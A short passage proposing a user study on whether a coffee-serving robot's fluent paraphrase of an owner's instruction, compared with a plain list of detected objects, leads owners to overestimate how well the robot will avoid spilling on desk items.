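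An experiment with the coffee robot could measure how much a fluent reply hides the robot's mistakes. Owners would give the robot an instruction, read its reply and predict which objects on the desk the robot would keep the coffee away from. Half would read a fluent paraphrase of their instruction, and half would see only a list of the objects the robot had detected and planned to protect. If the first group predicted more successes even though the robot made the same mistakes for both groups, the fluent reply would have hidden those mistakes.
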